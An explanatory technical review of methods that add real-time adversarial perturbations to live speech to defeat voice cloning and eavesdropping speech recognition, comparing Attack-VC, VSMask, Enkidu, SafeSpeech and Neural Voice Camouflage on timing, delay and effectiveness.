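# Protecting live speech from voice cloning with real-time perturbations

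## How voices are cloned and how a perturbation interferes

Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. It is used in dubbing, audiobooks and aids for people with speech impairments, and also in fraud. A protective perturbation is a deliberate change to a speech signal, usually a little added noise, that leaves the speech usable for listeners but makes a cloning model copy the voice wrongly. Most work on these perturbations starts from a finished recording, such as a clip someone is about to post. Calls, meetings and broadcasts are harder to protect because the sound reaches other people while the speaker is still talking.

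Nobody has a good count of the harm from voice cloning. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance that estimated Americans lost roughly $68 billion to scams of every kind in 2025. AI or a deepfake played a part in 12% of the reported scams, which is probably an undercount because victims often cannot tell. CNN's *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise* gives the FBI's figure for AI-related scams that year as $893 million, but that includes phishing emails and romance scams. Both articles describe Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian who heard what sounded like her daughter crying for help and wired $5,400 to Mexico over five hours while her daughter was at work.

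### From a short sample to new speech

A cloning model needs the words to be spoken and the voice to speak them in. In the design that *Defending Your Voice* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) aims to disrupt, a content encoder extracts what the new speech should say, and a separate speaker encoder turns a sample of the person's voice into a speaker embedding. This is a list of numbers describing the voice (128 numbers in one of the two models tested, 256 in the other). Embeddings of the same speaker cluster closely together, whatever the speaker is saying, and those of different speakers lie further apart. A decoder combines the content and the embedding into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into audio.

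An attacker can type the words for a text-to-speech model to say in the victim's voice, or use voice conversion, where somebody speaks the words and the model changes only the voice. Voice conversion lets a scammer hold a conversation in the stolen voice. As Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *De-AntiFake*, both methods take the victim's voice from the sample in the same way, through embeddings, so one perturbation can in principle interfere with either.

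Models also differ in how much speech they need. Zero-shot cloning works from one short sample, without further training on that person's voice. Fine-tuning trains the model further on many recordings of one speaker. The company ElevenLabs sells both. According to its explainer *Voice cloning*, under two minutes of audio can yield a usable instant clone, while the fine-tuned product needs about 30 minutes of good recordings and gives a more consistent voice. The security firm McAfee got what it rated an 85% match from three seconds of audio, according to Arshad. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models and found that similarity to the real speaker rose quickly until the sample reached roughly 8 to 12 seconds, which is as long as a single answer in a meeting can last, and then levelled off.

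Some of the newest models use the voice sample without reducing it to a single embedding. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts current systems by what the generating part of the model receives. In XTTS, Chatterbox-TTS and MiniMax-Speech, it receives a speaker embedding. Systems descended from VALL-E instead convert the sample into discrete audio tokens, numbered codes that each stand for a short slice of sound. They place these codes, with a transcript of the sample, before the speech to be generated, and the model continues in the same voice, much as a text model continues a passage. MOSS-TTS, described in *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (SII-OpenMOSS Team, 2026), also uses audio tokens but doesn't require the transcript.

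Some models can clone a voice in more than one way. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes cloning from three seconds of speech using either an embedding or tokens paired with their text. The second method keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. One of the team's two tokenizers produces 12.5 sets of 16 codes a second, so a three-second sample becomes about 600 codes. The first code in each set mainly carries content, and the other 15 carry acoustic detail. CosyVoice 2 uses several representations of the sample at once. Its tokens capture the words well but need not contain the timbre, so a second stage also receives a speaker embedding and the sample's spectrogram (*Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data*, 2026). A perturbation that shifts one embedding may therefore leave other descriptions of the voice largely intact.

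### The Attack-VC objective

Huang and colleagues' method, which later papers call Attack-VC, was the first to turn this dependence on the sample against the cloning model. They tried three versions. One changed the final output, one changed the embedding, and one fed the output back into the speaker encoder. Changing the embedding gave the best balance of protection and speed, partly because only the speaker encoder has to run. Its objective is to choose the perturbation δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

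L(E(x + δ), E(y)) − λ · L(E(x + δ), E(x)), with no element of δ larger than ε in size.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the speech of the protected speaker, the person whose voice the method defends, in the form of a spectrogram. δ is a grid of the same dimensions, and x + δ is the protected speech.
- E is the speaker encoder, so E(x + δ) is the embedding that the cloning model will extract from the protected speech.
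- y is a recording of the target speaker, a different person whom the defender chooses and towards whose voice the perturbation steers the clone.
- L is a measure of the distance between two embeddings.
- λ sets how much weight moving away from the protected speaker has, relative to moving towards the target. Huang and colleagues used 0.1.
- ε is the size limit that keeps the perturbation faint. In their tests 0.05 to 0.075 worked well. From 0.1 upwards the protected speech itself stopped resembling its speaker, at least to verification software.

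The first term pulls the embedding towards the target speaker and the second pushes it away from the protected speaker. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested the push without a target in *VSMask*, the paper that introduced a forecasting system for live speech. The clone came out noisy but still sounded like the victim. A target helps, even though the defender does not care whose voice the clone ends up with, because it steers the optimisation towards an embedding from which the decoder can produce a coherent, different voice. Both teams usually chose a target of the opposite sex to maximise the difference.

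### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings had two numbers instead of hundreds. The protected speaker's embedding is (1, 0) and the target speaker's is (0, 1). Suppose also that the clone reproduces exactly the voice its embedding describes, and that the speaker verification software judging it uses the same embeddings. This software decides whether two recordings come from the same person. It scores them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It accepts a clone that scores above 0.25 against the protected speaker's real voice. The comparison below of four possible results uses mean squared error as the distance L and sets λ to 0.1.

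| Embedding of the sample | Distance to target | Distance to protected speaker | Objective | Cosine score | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), no perturbation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | accepts |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.60 | accepts |
| (0.2, 0.98) | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.20 | rejects |
| (3, 0) | 5.00 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 1.00 | accepts |

A score of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. The embedding (0.6, 0.8) is only 53 degrees from the protected speaker's, so the clone still passes verification, even though the embedding is already closer to the target than to the protected speaker. The embedding (3, 0) is furthest from the protected speaker, so a defender who only maximised that distance would choose it over (0.2, 0.98). But its direction is unchanged, so verification still matches it to the protected speaker. Something similar may explain the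 noisy but recognisable clones in the VSMask test, though this is not stated in the paper. The full objective ranks (3, 0) last because it is far from the target.

### Why the usual computation fails on live speech

The defender cannot choose an embedding directly, only a δ that produces it. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD), usually credited to Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The gradient tells the defender, for every element of δ, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the objective. Each iteration moves every element a small step α in the direction that lowers it, then cuts back any element that has gone past the limit:

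δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(gradient), −ε, ε)

Many small steps find much more effective perturbations than one large step, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes of the same method in image recognition. Attack-VC enforces the limit slightly differently, by writing δ as ε · tanh(w), which can never exceed ε. It adjusts w over 1,500 iterations with Adam, a common optimiser. Later papers, including VSMask, still call this PGD.

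Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals. In a white-box setting, the defender has this access to the attacker's model. In a black-box setting, the defender has to compute δ on a surrogate model they can inspect, hoping the effect carries over to the attacker's. Huang and colleagues played clones of protected speech to listeners and asked whether the speaker was the same. For one of their two cloning models, 58% of the answers were "different, absolutely sure" in the white-box setting and 41% in the black-box setting. Their surrogate was a retrained copy with the same architecture, so this was about the easiest kind of black-box test.

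PGD is hard to use on live speech for two reasons. First, it needs the whole utterance, because the encoder condenses all of it into one embedding and the best change at any moment depends on the rest. By the time a sentence is complete, the people on the call have heard it. Second, PGD is slow. When Wang and colleagues ran 1,500 iterations for comparison with VSMask, the computation took about 20 times the length of the audio, a real-time coefficient (processing time divided by audio length) of about 20. At that rate, a ten-second sentence would take more than three minutes, and they expected worse on devices without a powerful graphics processor. Faster hardware would shorten the computation, but PGD would still need the whole utterance, so live methods forecast the perturbation, prepare it in advance or hold the speech back briefly.

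### Recording now, cloning later

The attacker does not face this time pressure, because the cloning happens after the recording. In the threat that Wang and colleagues describe for VSMask, the attacker joins a group chat or public online meeting and saves the audio, downloads a video from social media, or records a nearby conversation on a phone. CNN reports that some scammers clone a voice from an earlier scam call that they secretly recorded. A crowded meeting offers little protection, because software can separate one voice from the others, although ElevenLabs warns that this becomes unreliable when people talk over each other or have similar voices.

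Access to a cloning model is not much of a barrier either. Arshad reports that when Consumer Reports assessed six commercial products in March 2025, four of them, including ElevenLabs, required only a ticked box to confirm the speaker's consent. ElevenLabs describes a voice check on both of its cloning products, but nobody controls who uses the open models. An attacker who gets a poor clone can try another model, or first process the audio to remove the perturbation, which researchers call purification. The defender cannot change the perturbation once someone else has recorded the speech.

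### How researchers measure success

According to Fan and colleagues, the defender wants the protected speech to still sound like the speaker to other people, but wants a clone made from it to fool neither people nor speaker verification systems.

The basic measure for the software half of the second condition is the similarity score from the worked example, which is the cosine similarity between the embedding of a clone and that of the person's real speech. The VSMask tests used a threshold of 0.25, the default in the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain (Rouhe, Plantinga and colleagues, *speechbrain.inference.speaker module*). Thresholds are specific to the software. Huang and colleagues used a different verification model with a threshold of 0.683, so a score of 0.5 would pass in the VSMask tests but fail in theirs.

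The attack success rate is the share of cloned samples that speaker verification accepts as the protected speaker. A defender wants this rate to be low compared with the rate for unprotected speech. In the main VSMask experiment, speaker verification accepted between 86% and 93% of clones made from unprotected speech, depending on the sexes of the two speakers.

However, a clone that passes verification may not fool a person. Huang and colleagues selected unprotected clones that their verification software had all accepted, then played them to people. For AutoVC, one of the two models, listeners judged the clone and the real speaker to be the same person in only about 27% of answers. A fall in the attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a relative would be less likely to be fooled over the phone, unless listening tests support it.

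Word error rate measures how intelligible the words in a recording are. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and the rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If a five-word sentence is transcribed as ten unrelated words, five count as wrong and five as extra, so the rate is 200%. Good clones have low rates. Confucius4-TTS, for example, averages 3.73% on a public test in which the sample and the new speech are in different languages. A high rate on the protected speech is a drawback, since the people on the call may struggle to follow it, but a high rate on the clone helps the defender, because a scammer has little use for a voice that resembles the victim but garbles the message.

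## How much time live speech allows

Researchers describe many methods for live speech as "real time", but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Four quantities are involved, and a method can do well on one and badly on another:

- Preparation time is how long it takes to set a method up for a particular speaker, for example by training a model on their recordings. This can happen the day before a call.
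- Input length is how much speech has to arrive before the software can start computing a perturbation.
- Processing time is how long the computation then takes. The real-time coefficient reflects only this quantity.
- Added delay is the time between the moment someone makes a sound and the moment their device sends the protected version.

People on a call notice only the delay that a protection system adds, but several different figures could be quoted as its speed. For VSMask, Wang and colleagues report a preparation time of under five minutes, an input length of 1.25 seconds, a processing time of about 0.2 seconds and no added delay.

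### Holding the voice back

The most direct way to protect live speech is to process it in line. The software collects a block of speech, computes a perturbation for it and sends the result. Suppose that each block is one second long and the real-time coefficient is 0.5, so a block takes half a second to process. If the speaker starts talking at 0 seconds, the first block is complete at 1 second and can go out at 1.5 seconds at the earliest. The second block is complete at 2 seconds and ready at 2.5 seconds, just as the first one finishes playing. The listener hears continuous speech, but all of it is 1.5 seconds late.

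For a block of length B and a real-time coefficient r, the general rule is:

added delay ≥ B + r · B, provided that r ≤ 1.

If r is above 1, the software falls further and further behind. At 1.2, the lag grows by 0.2 seconds for every second of speech, reaching 12 seconds after a minute. A coefficient below 1 prevents this but doesn't remove the first B in the formula, which is the time spent waiting for a block of speech. With one-second blocks, even an infinitely fast computer would delay the voice by one second.

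If processing a block of speech takes less time than speaking it, there need be no gaps between blocks, but the speech still goes out late. *SpeechShield*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues on a method that can process live speech in segments, states that a coefficient (processing time divided by audio length) below 1 ensures no perceptible pause. On the paper's shortest group of clips, which averaged 3.4 seconds, the coefficient was 0.56, so a live speaker's first word would go out about 5.3 seconds late, after 3.4 seconds of recording and 1.9 seconds of processing.

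Telephone engineers have long planned for the same effect, since speech codecs, the programs that compress a voice for transmission, also work on blocks, which engineers call frames. ITU-T's *One-way transmission time* (2003) gives the standard planning formula for codec delay as twice the frame size plus the look-ahead. The codec needs one frame's length to collect the speech and is assumed to need another to process it, which is the rule above with r equal to 1. The look-ahead is any speech beyond the frame that the codec examines before it can finish. A perturbation method that uses later speech to choose the best change would add delay in the same way.

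### Forecasting instead

A forecasting method sends the voice immediately and adds a perturbation that it computed from earlier speech. The voice is never late, but the perturbation has to suit sounds that the speaker has not yet made. How far ahead it has to reach depends on how long the device takes to capture the sound, compute the perturbation and play it or mix it in:

forecast distance ≥ capture time + computing time + playback time.

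Suppose the software needs one second of speech as input, the three times add up to 0.3 seconds, and each forecast covers 0.4 seconds. The speaker again starts at 0 seconds. The software has its first input at 1 second and the perturbation is ready at 1.3 seconds, so it has to fit whatever the speaker says between 1.3 and 1.7 seconds. The next forecast uses speech up to 1.4 seconds to cover 1.7 to 2.1 seconds, and so on.

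The first 1.3 seconds have no forecast. In general:

unforecast opening = input length + forecast distance.

For VSMask, this is 1.25 + 0.4 = 1.65 seconds, which Wang and colleagues cover with a universal perturbation made in advance.

If a computer is too slow for in-line processing, the listener hears a gap or a growing lag. With forecasting, the call sounds normal, but the perturbation arrives late and lands on sounds it was not meant for, so the protection may weaken without anybody noticing. Forecasting further ahead leaves a larger safety margin, but Wang and colleagues warn that it also makes the protection worse. They chose 0.4 seconds, about twice their measured processing time, which includes about 13 milliseconds for the prediction and about 200 milliseconds for converting between audio and spectrograms. Any delay from the microphone, the audio drivers and playback has to fit within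 the remaining 0.2 seconds.

A system could also combine delay with forecasting. Delaying the voice by a tenth of a second would shorten both the required forecast and the unprotected opening by that amount. A fixed pattern prepared in advance avoids most of the timing problem, because the software can apply it without first knowing what the speaker is saying.

### What callers and viewers tolerate

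G.114, published by ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, is the usual reference for delay in calls. ITU-T lists the 2003 edition as the one in force. It covers the one-way delay from the speaker's mouth to the listener's ear, whatever the cause. ITU-T expects most applications to feel essentially immediate if this delay stays below 150 milliseconds, although some highly interactive tasks can suffer at less than 100. It also advises against planning any network with a delay above 400 milliseconds. These figures are for calls with no other problems. Echo or distorted speech lowers the quality at any given delay, and an audible perturbation might well do the same.

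Protection software can't use the whole 150 milliseconds, because the network also adds delay. ITU-T's planning values are 80 to 110 milliseconds for a mobile network, 260 for a satellite at an altitude of 36,000 kilometres, and 5 for every 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre. The mobile figure is old, and current networks may well be faster. If the network takes 80 milliseconds, 70 are left for the software. At a coefficient of 0.5, the blocks could then be at most 47 milliseconds long, which is shorter than most syllables. Allowing a total delay of 400 milliseconds would raise that limit to about 213 milliseconds, but the call would feel slow.

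The one-second blocks in the earlier example are therefore far too long for conversation. They add 1.5 seconds of delay, which is almost four times the 400-millisecond limit even without network delay. If both people used such a system, someone who asked a question would wait an extra three seconds for the answer.

Live streams allow more time. *Toward One-Second Latency* (Bentaleb, Lim and colleagues, 2023) divides streaming into five categories by the delay between camera or microphone and playback. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the in-line rule to each category.

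| Use | End-to-end delay | Room for holding speech back |
|---|---|---|
| Video conferencing, cloud gaming | Tens of milliseconds, up to 100 | Almost none |
| Live commentary, betting, auctions | 1 second or less | A fraction of a second |
| Premium sport, financial news, esports | 1 to 10 seconds | About a second, more at the slow end |
| Most internet streams | 10 to 45 seconds | Several seconds |
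| One-way events for large audiences | 45 seconds or more | Several seconds or more |

A method that adds five seconds of delay is unusable in a meeting, but viewers of a one-way stream might not notice the delay if the broadcaster delays the picture to match. It would matter more to a streamer who answers viewers' questions. In an interview with a remote guest, the audience can wait, but the delay would disrupt the conversation between host and guest. If they both trust the line between them, the broadcaster could leave it unprotected and apply the method only to the public stream.

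When an eavesdropper in the same room records speech on a phone a metre away, the voice reaches the microphone directly. The defender can't delay the voice to process it in-line, however fast the computer is, and can only add sound to it. That added sound must be based on a prediction of the speech or on patterns prepared in advance.

### The coefficients in the Enkidu paper

*Enkidu* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of speeds. It presents a method that repeats one prepared noise pattern over anything a speaker says, and it lists real-time coefficients for this method and six others. The table shows the four most relevant coefficients, with the processing time each implies for ten seconds of speech.

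| Method | How it works | Coefficient | Processing time for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | Optimises a new perturbation for each recording | 28.2 | 282 seconds |
| VSMask | Forecasts the perturbation | 0.213 | 2.13 seconds |
| V-Cloak | Disguises the speaker's identity in a single pass through a trained model | 0.011 | 0.11 seconds |
| Enkidu | Applies a prepared pattern | 0.004 | 0.04 seconds |

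The paper's claim of a speed-up of up to 7,000 times is based on the gap between AntiFake and Enkidu. Adding a ready-made pattern plausibly takes thousands of times less work than computing a new perturbation for every clip. But the numbers leave out much that matters for live use.

The coefficients exclude preparation time. In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues optimised the pattern on 70 of 100 utterances by one speaker. The utterances averaged 4.94 seconds, so this was nearly six minutes of speech. VSMask's coefficient also excludes training time.

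They also exclude the wait for audio. Feng and colleagues timed Enkidu on clips of 1 to 100 seconds and describe using it to protect a recording before publishing it. Live software would have to apply the pattern to much shorter pieces, so the fixed time needed to start each computation would make up a larger share of the processing time. A coefficient from long clips may therefore make live processing look faster than it would be.

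Feng and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the figures for the other methods, so these are hard to check. They give AntiFake a coefficient of 28.2, but Liu and colleagues ran it and got coefficients between 3.7 and 6.9, depending on the length of the clip. Liu and colleagues stopped each computation as soon as the protection reached a set strength, which may account for some of the difference. AntiFake is too slow for live speech at any of these coefficients, but a speed-up calculated from 28.2 could be several times too large.

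The VSMask figure of 0.213 looks like a mistake. Wang and colleagues' two timings, 13 and 200 milliseconds, add up to 0.213 seconds, so Feng and colleagues may have copied a number of seconds into a column of ratios. If VSMask spends that time on every 0.4-second stretch of perturbation, its coefficient is about 0.53. Feng and colleagues also report inconsistent coefficients for their own system, Enkidu. Their table lists 0.004, but their runtime test gives less than 0.0006 on a graphics processor and less than 0.001 on an ordinary processor.

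Correcting these numbers would hardly change which methods suit a conversation. VSMask adds no delay with a coefficient of either 0.213 or 0.53, as long as each forecast is ready in time. AntiFake would be unsuitable even at 0.01, because it has to wait for the recording to end.

### SafeSpeech's 14 seconds and VSMask's 300

The timing comparison in *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is confused in a different way. The method computes a perturbation with a surrogate model and can reuse it on other speech by the same person. In the live test, a laptop recorded about five seconds of somebody reading aloud and sent the recording to a computer with a powerful graphics processor. That computer generated a perturbation and sent it back, and a loudspeaker played it continuously while the person went on reading. The whole process took an average of 13.9 seconds over ten runs, including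 10.6 seconds to generate the perturbation and 0.4 seconds for transmission.

Zhang and colleagues call this a lead time of 14 seconds and contrast it with VSMask, which they say takes about 300 seconds "to predict a speaker". That figure matches the training time that Wang and colleagues give, which is under five minutes on one graphics card. Training happens once per speaker, before the call, and a prediction takes 13 milliseconds, so training does not delay protection during the call.

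It is reasonable to compare SafeSpeech's preparation time of 14 seconds with VSMask's 300, and the comparison favours SafeSpeech when someone has to speak without notice. VSMask needs recordings of the speaker beforehand, whereas SafeSpeech can start from the first five seconds of the talk. The speaker is unprotected during the 14 seconds, but the voice isn't delayed, since it reaches the room directly throughout. The unprotected time may be longer, because 13.9 seconds is too short to include both five seconds of recording and 11 seconds of generation and transmission. If the 13.9 seconds were counted from the end of the recording, the speaker would be unprotected for about 19 seconds.

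That gap is serious because the RVCBench results suggest that recording only the start of the talk would give an attacker enough speech to clone the speaker's voice.

The processing time may also vary considerably between set-ups. Liu and colleagues put it at about 23 seconds for a five-second sample on the same type of graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues used a lightweight surrogate model for their live test, which probably explains much of the difference.

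SafeSpeech's users could avoid the delay by computing the perturbation before they speak. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation from one recording and cut or extended it to fit others by the same speaker. Clones from a model fine-tuned on the perturbed recordings had an average similarity of 0.197 to the real voice, below the usual threshold of 0.25. The attacker's model was the same one Zhang and colleagues had used as the surrogate, so an unfamiliar model might do better. Still, the test suggests that a speaker could prepare the perturbation from an old recording and play it from the first word.

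## Forecasting a perturbation for speech not yet spoken

Forecasting was first used to prevent transcription. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) tried to stop speech recognition software from transcribing a conversation that a nearby microphone picks up, without disturbing the people talking. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, and a year later Wang and colleagues used the same idea against voice cloning in VSMask. At least one earlier attempt, from 2019, also perturbed speech as it streamed in, but Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) note in *Hearing the Unspoken* that it targeted software that only classifies keywords.

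The aim is to garble the transcript, so the recogniser's word error rate on the protected speech measures success. A high rate is good for the speaker, provided people can still understand what is said.

### One perturbation for several continuations

The Camouflage network takes in the last two seconds of sound and, without predicting the speaker's next words, produces a single perturbation that should work reasonably well however the speech continues. Chiquier and colleagues describe this as hedging the bet.

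Suppose someone has just said "I'll call you", and only three words can follow. The table gives made-up probabilities that a recogniser will get the next word wrong under three perturbations.

| Next word | Chance of this word | Tuned to "tomorrow" | Tuned to "later" | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 50% | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| later | 30% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| back | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
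| Average | | 50% | 34% | 68% |

Guessing the most likely word and tuning the perturbation to it gives an average of 50%. The compromise is weaker than a correct guess on both "tomorrow" and "later", but it averages 68% because it never fails badly. A universal perturbation is also a compromise, but a forecast can be more specific because it only has to cover what might plausibly follow these two seconds of this person's speech, rather than everything anyone might say.

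### The training objective

Training uses finished recordings, so the "future" is available for checking the result. The network gets only the earlier part of a recording, and the recogniser then transcribes the later part with the network's perturbation added. The objective is to choose the network's internal settings θ so that this quantity is as large as possible on average over the training recordings:

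L(R(x_later + g(x_past; θ)), y_later), with no element of the perturbation larger than ε in size.

Here g is the network, x_past is the speech it receives, and x_later is later speech from the same recording. R is the recogniser, y_later is the correct transcript of x_later, and L measures how badly the recogniser's output fits that transcript.

The formula doesn't list possible continuations explicitly, but the network learns to hedge across them because the formula averages over training recordings. If two recordings sound much the same for two seconds and then diverge, the network will produce much the same perturbation for both, and training rewards it for how much that perturbation harms both continuations.

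Apart from the loss, the method differs from Attack-VC mainly in that it optimises θ, which is used for every later recording, instead of a δ for a single recording. Training takes a lot of computation because each step runs the recogniser on perturbed speech and computes gradients back through it to the network. Chiquier and colleagues needed about two days on eight graphics processors. After training, the device does not need the recogniser, the transcript or gradients. It runs the network once for each new stretch of speech, which takes 0.014 seconds.

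Each run of the network produces half a second of perturbation, for speech that begins half a second after the input ends. Speech from 0 to 2 seconds therefore yields the perturbation for 2.5 to 3 seconds, and the first 2.5 seconds have no forecast. The network's computation takes very little of the half-second lead, leaving almost all of it for capturing the sound and playing the perturbation into the room.

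The lead is fixed during training, so a user could not adjust it later. Chiquier and colleagues retrained the network for each of the other delays they tested. A device with slower audio hardware would need its own network, or one trained for the slowest device anyone is likely to use.

The perturbation was limited to 0.008 of the speech's peak amplitude, about 42 decibels below the loudest moment. It is much closer in level to quiet consonants, and pauses contain no speech to cover it.

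### What foresight is worth

Chiquier and colleagues trained the network against DeepSpeech, an established speech recogniser, and compared it with two versions of PGD. One computed a perturbation on past audio and applied it to the speech that came next, as a live system would have to. The other computed the perturbation on the same speech it was applied to, which is impossible in a live conversation.

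| Perturbation | Speech available to the method | Word error rate on DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.3% |
| PGD on past audio | Past only | 20.5% |
| Forecasting | Past only | 80.2% |
| PGD on the speech itself | Past and future | 100.9% |

PGD adds 89.6 percentage points to the error rate when it is computed on the speech being protected, but only 9.2 when it is computed on past audio. The perturbation fits the sounds it was computed on, and the speaker is making different ones by the time it plays. Forecasting from the same past audio adds 68.9 points, which is 77% of what PGD achieves with access to the speech itself.

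Most of the loss from working live therefore came from optimising for the wrong stretch of speech, and much less came from not knowing what the speaker would say. The last 20.7 points are a rough estimate of what knowing the speech in advance would add. This may be an overestimate, because PGD also refines its perturbation for each recording over many iterations, while the network generates its perturbation only once.

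*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* reports in its conference abstract that its method beats PGD on past audio by 3.9 times in word error rate and 6.6 times in character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. The larger advantage in character error rate suggests that many of the words the recogniser misheard under PGD were wrong by only a letter or two, and that a reader could often have guessed them.

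The camouflage disrupted human transcribers far less than it did DeepSpeech. People made only 4% more errors with camouflaged speech than with clean speech. This is good evidence that the words stay intelligible, although listeners may still find the noise tiresome.

The effect was much weaker on Wav2Vec2, a recogniser the network had not trained against. Wav2Vec2's word error rate was 28.0%, so an eavesdropper using it would still have read most of the conversation.

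### Does the network really forecast?

A network trained this way could score well without forecasting anything. It might learn one noise pattern that causes DeepSpeech to make errors whatever the speaker says, and produce that pattern every time with small variations. Chiquier and colleagues ran two tests relevant to this possibility.

In the first test, they swapped perturbations between utterances, so that each recording received a perturbation forecast for a different one. The word error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%, which was still 23.7 points higher than for clean speech, or about a third of the original effect. That third is the effect of the network's output on speech in general, and the rest depended on matching the perturbation to the right recording.

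The swap alone doesn't show what the perturbation is matched to. Another recording may differ in speaker, pitch, loudness and background as well as words, and the network could be adapting to any of these. Most of them change little during an utterance, so a perturbation suited only to the speaker or the microphone should work about as well a little early or late. In the second test, shifting the perturbation in time weakened its effect. The network was therefore also fitting its output to what would happen at particular moments, which is forecasting in a meaningful sense.

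### A test on newer recognisers

DeepSpeech dates from the mid-2010s, and recognisers have improved enormously since. The most useful newer test is by Xie and colleagues, who rebuilt the Camouflage generator and trained it against a large version of Wav2Vec 2.0, which gets about 2% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings. They also designed their own generator, in two versions. One uses only sound. The other also predicts words, which Camouflage avoids. The recogniser transcribes the speech so far, the language model Llama 3 8B continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens (words or parts of words), and the generator receives this text along with the sound.

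Each method could use the first 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds of a recording. It then perturbed the next three seconds after a gap of 0, 0.5 or 1 second. The gap represents the time a real system would need. The perturbation had 1% of the energy of the speech it covered. The table shows the word error rates, averaged over the four input lengths.

| Method | No gap | 0.5-second gap | 1-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
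| Camouflage generator, rebuilt | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| New generator, sound only | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| New generator, sound and predicted words | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| New generator, sound and actual words | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| PGD on the whole recording | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

These figures can't be compared with the 80.2% on DeepSpeech, because only three seconds of each recording were perturbed, while the error rate covers the whole recording. Comparisons within the table are more informative. A universal perturbation beat the rebuilt Camouflage generator at every combination of input length and gap. The rebuilt version may perform worse than the original, since it had only four passes through the training data and a different limit on loudness. But even the new sound-only generator was just two to three points ahead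 of the universal perturbation. On this evidence, adapting the perturbation to the speaker's audio improves on a fixed pattern by much less than the swap test suggested.

The time spent predicting words cancels out the benefit of having them. The best single result with word prediction, an error rate of 35.6% with one second of input, assumes no gap. Xie and colleagues measured the system's processing time at 0.66 seconds on average, almost all of it spent on the language model, so only the one-second gap is realistic, and there the error rate is 17.0%. The sound-only generator runs in a few milliseconds and could easily work with a half-second gap, where it reaches 17.1%. A faster language model could change this, and Xie and colleagues expect that a smaller one would cut the delay substantially.

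It is also unclear why the predicted words help. When Xie and colleagues replaced them with the recogniser's transcript of the coming speech, the results were worse in nine of the twelve combinations. They conclude that the text does not need to match what the speaker goes on to say, which is odd if the benefit comes from knowing more about the future. Chance in training may explain part of this, since they used a single random seed and the results vary erratically between neighbouring settings. With one second of input, the word-predicting system's result falls from 35.6% to 16.3% as the gap grows to half a second, then rises to 18.9%. Their confidence intervals cover variation between recordings but not between training runs.

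The PGD row is another reason for caution. Xie and colleagues include PGD as an upper bound because it had the complete recording. Their own system scored higher, which they take as a sign that language can make up for missing audio. But a search that can adjust the perturbation to the actual recording should be very hard to beat, as it was in the DeepSpeech tests. Their PGD search ran for only 40 iterations, and a longer one might well have scored higher.

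The results were even weaker against recognisers not used in training. Perturbations that the word-predicting system had learned on Wav2Vec 2.0 produced error rates of 9% to 19% on HuBERT, a closely related model. On the small version of OpenAI's Whisper, the error rate stayed within about 1.5 points of the 4% for clean speech. Whisper first converts sound to a spectrogram and then generates its transcript one token at a time, so it can use the surrounding words to correct a word that the perturbation has obscured.

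AudioShield, the strongest recent protection against commercial recognisers, does not use forecasting. It applies a universal perturbation to a compressed representation of the speech and turns the result back into sound. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports AudioShield success rates above 75% on four commercial services and three other recognisers, including two based on large language models.

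### From words to voices

Forecasting a perturbation should be easier against voice cloning than against speech recognition. A recogniser's output changes with every word, so the perturbation has to change too, whereas a speaker's embedding hardly depends on the words. Two seconds of speech therefore already contain most of the information the encoder will extract from the next two. Universal perturbations should benefit for the same reason, so this doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

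*Adversarial Perturbation Prediction for Real-Time Protection of Speech Privacy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses speaker recognition, which is closer to cloning than transcription is because it deals with the voice itself. The team, from Harbin Institute of Technology and Shenzhen MSU-BIT University, is unrelated to the SafeSpeech paper. Their method first computes "seed" perturbations from speech it has already received. A model called PAPG then refines the seeds to fit the next stretch of speech, which the speaker has not yet produced. PGD on past audio lacks this second stage and applies its perturbation to sounds it does not fit, which is why it did so badly against DeepSpeech.

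The software generates the perturbation as the original speech plays, so it does not delay the voice. Across several speaker recognition methods, the perturbations cut top-1 accuracy, the share of recordings for which the recognition software's top match is the real speaker, by an average of 89%. The equal error rate rose to 36%. This is the error rate of verification software at the threshold where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the real speaker, and random guessing would give 50%.

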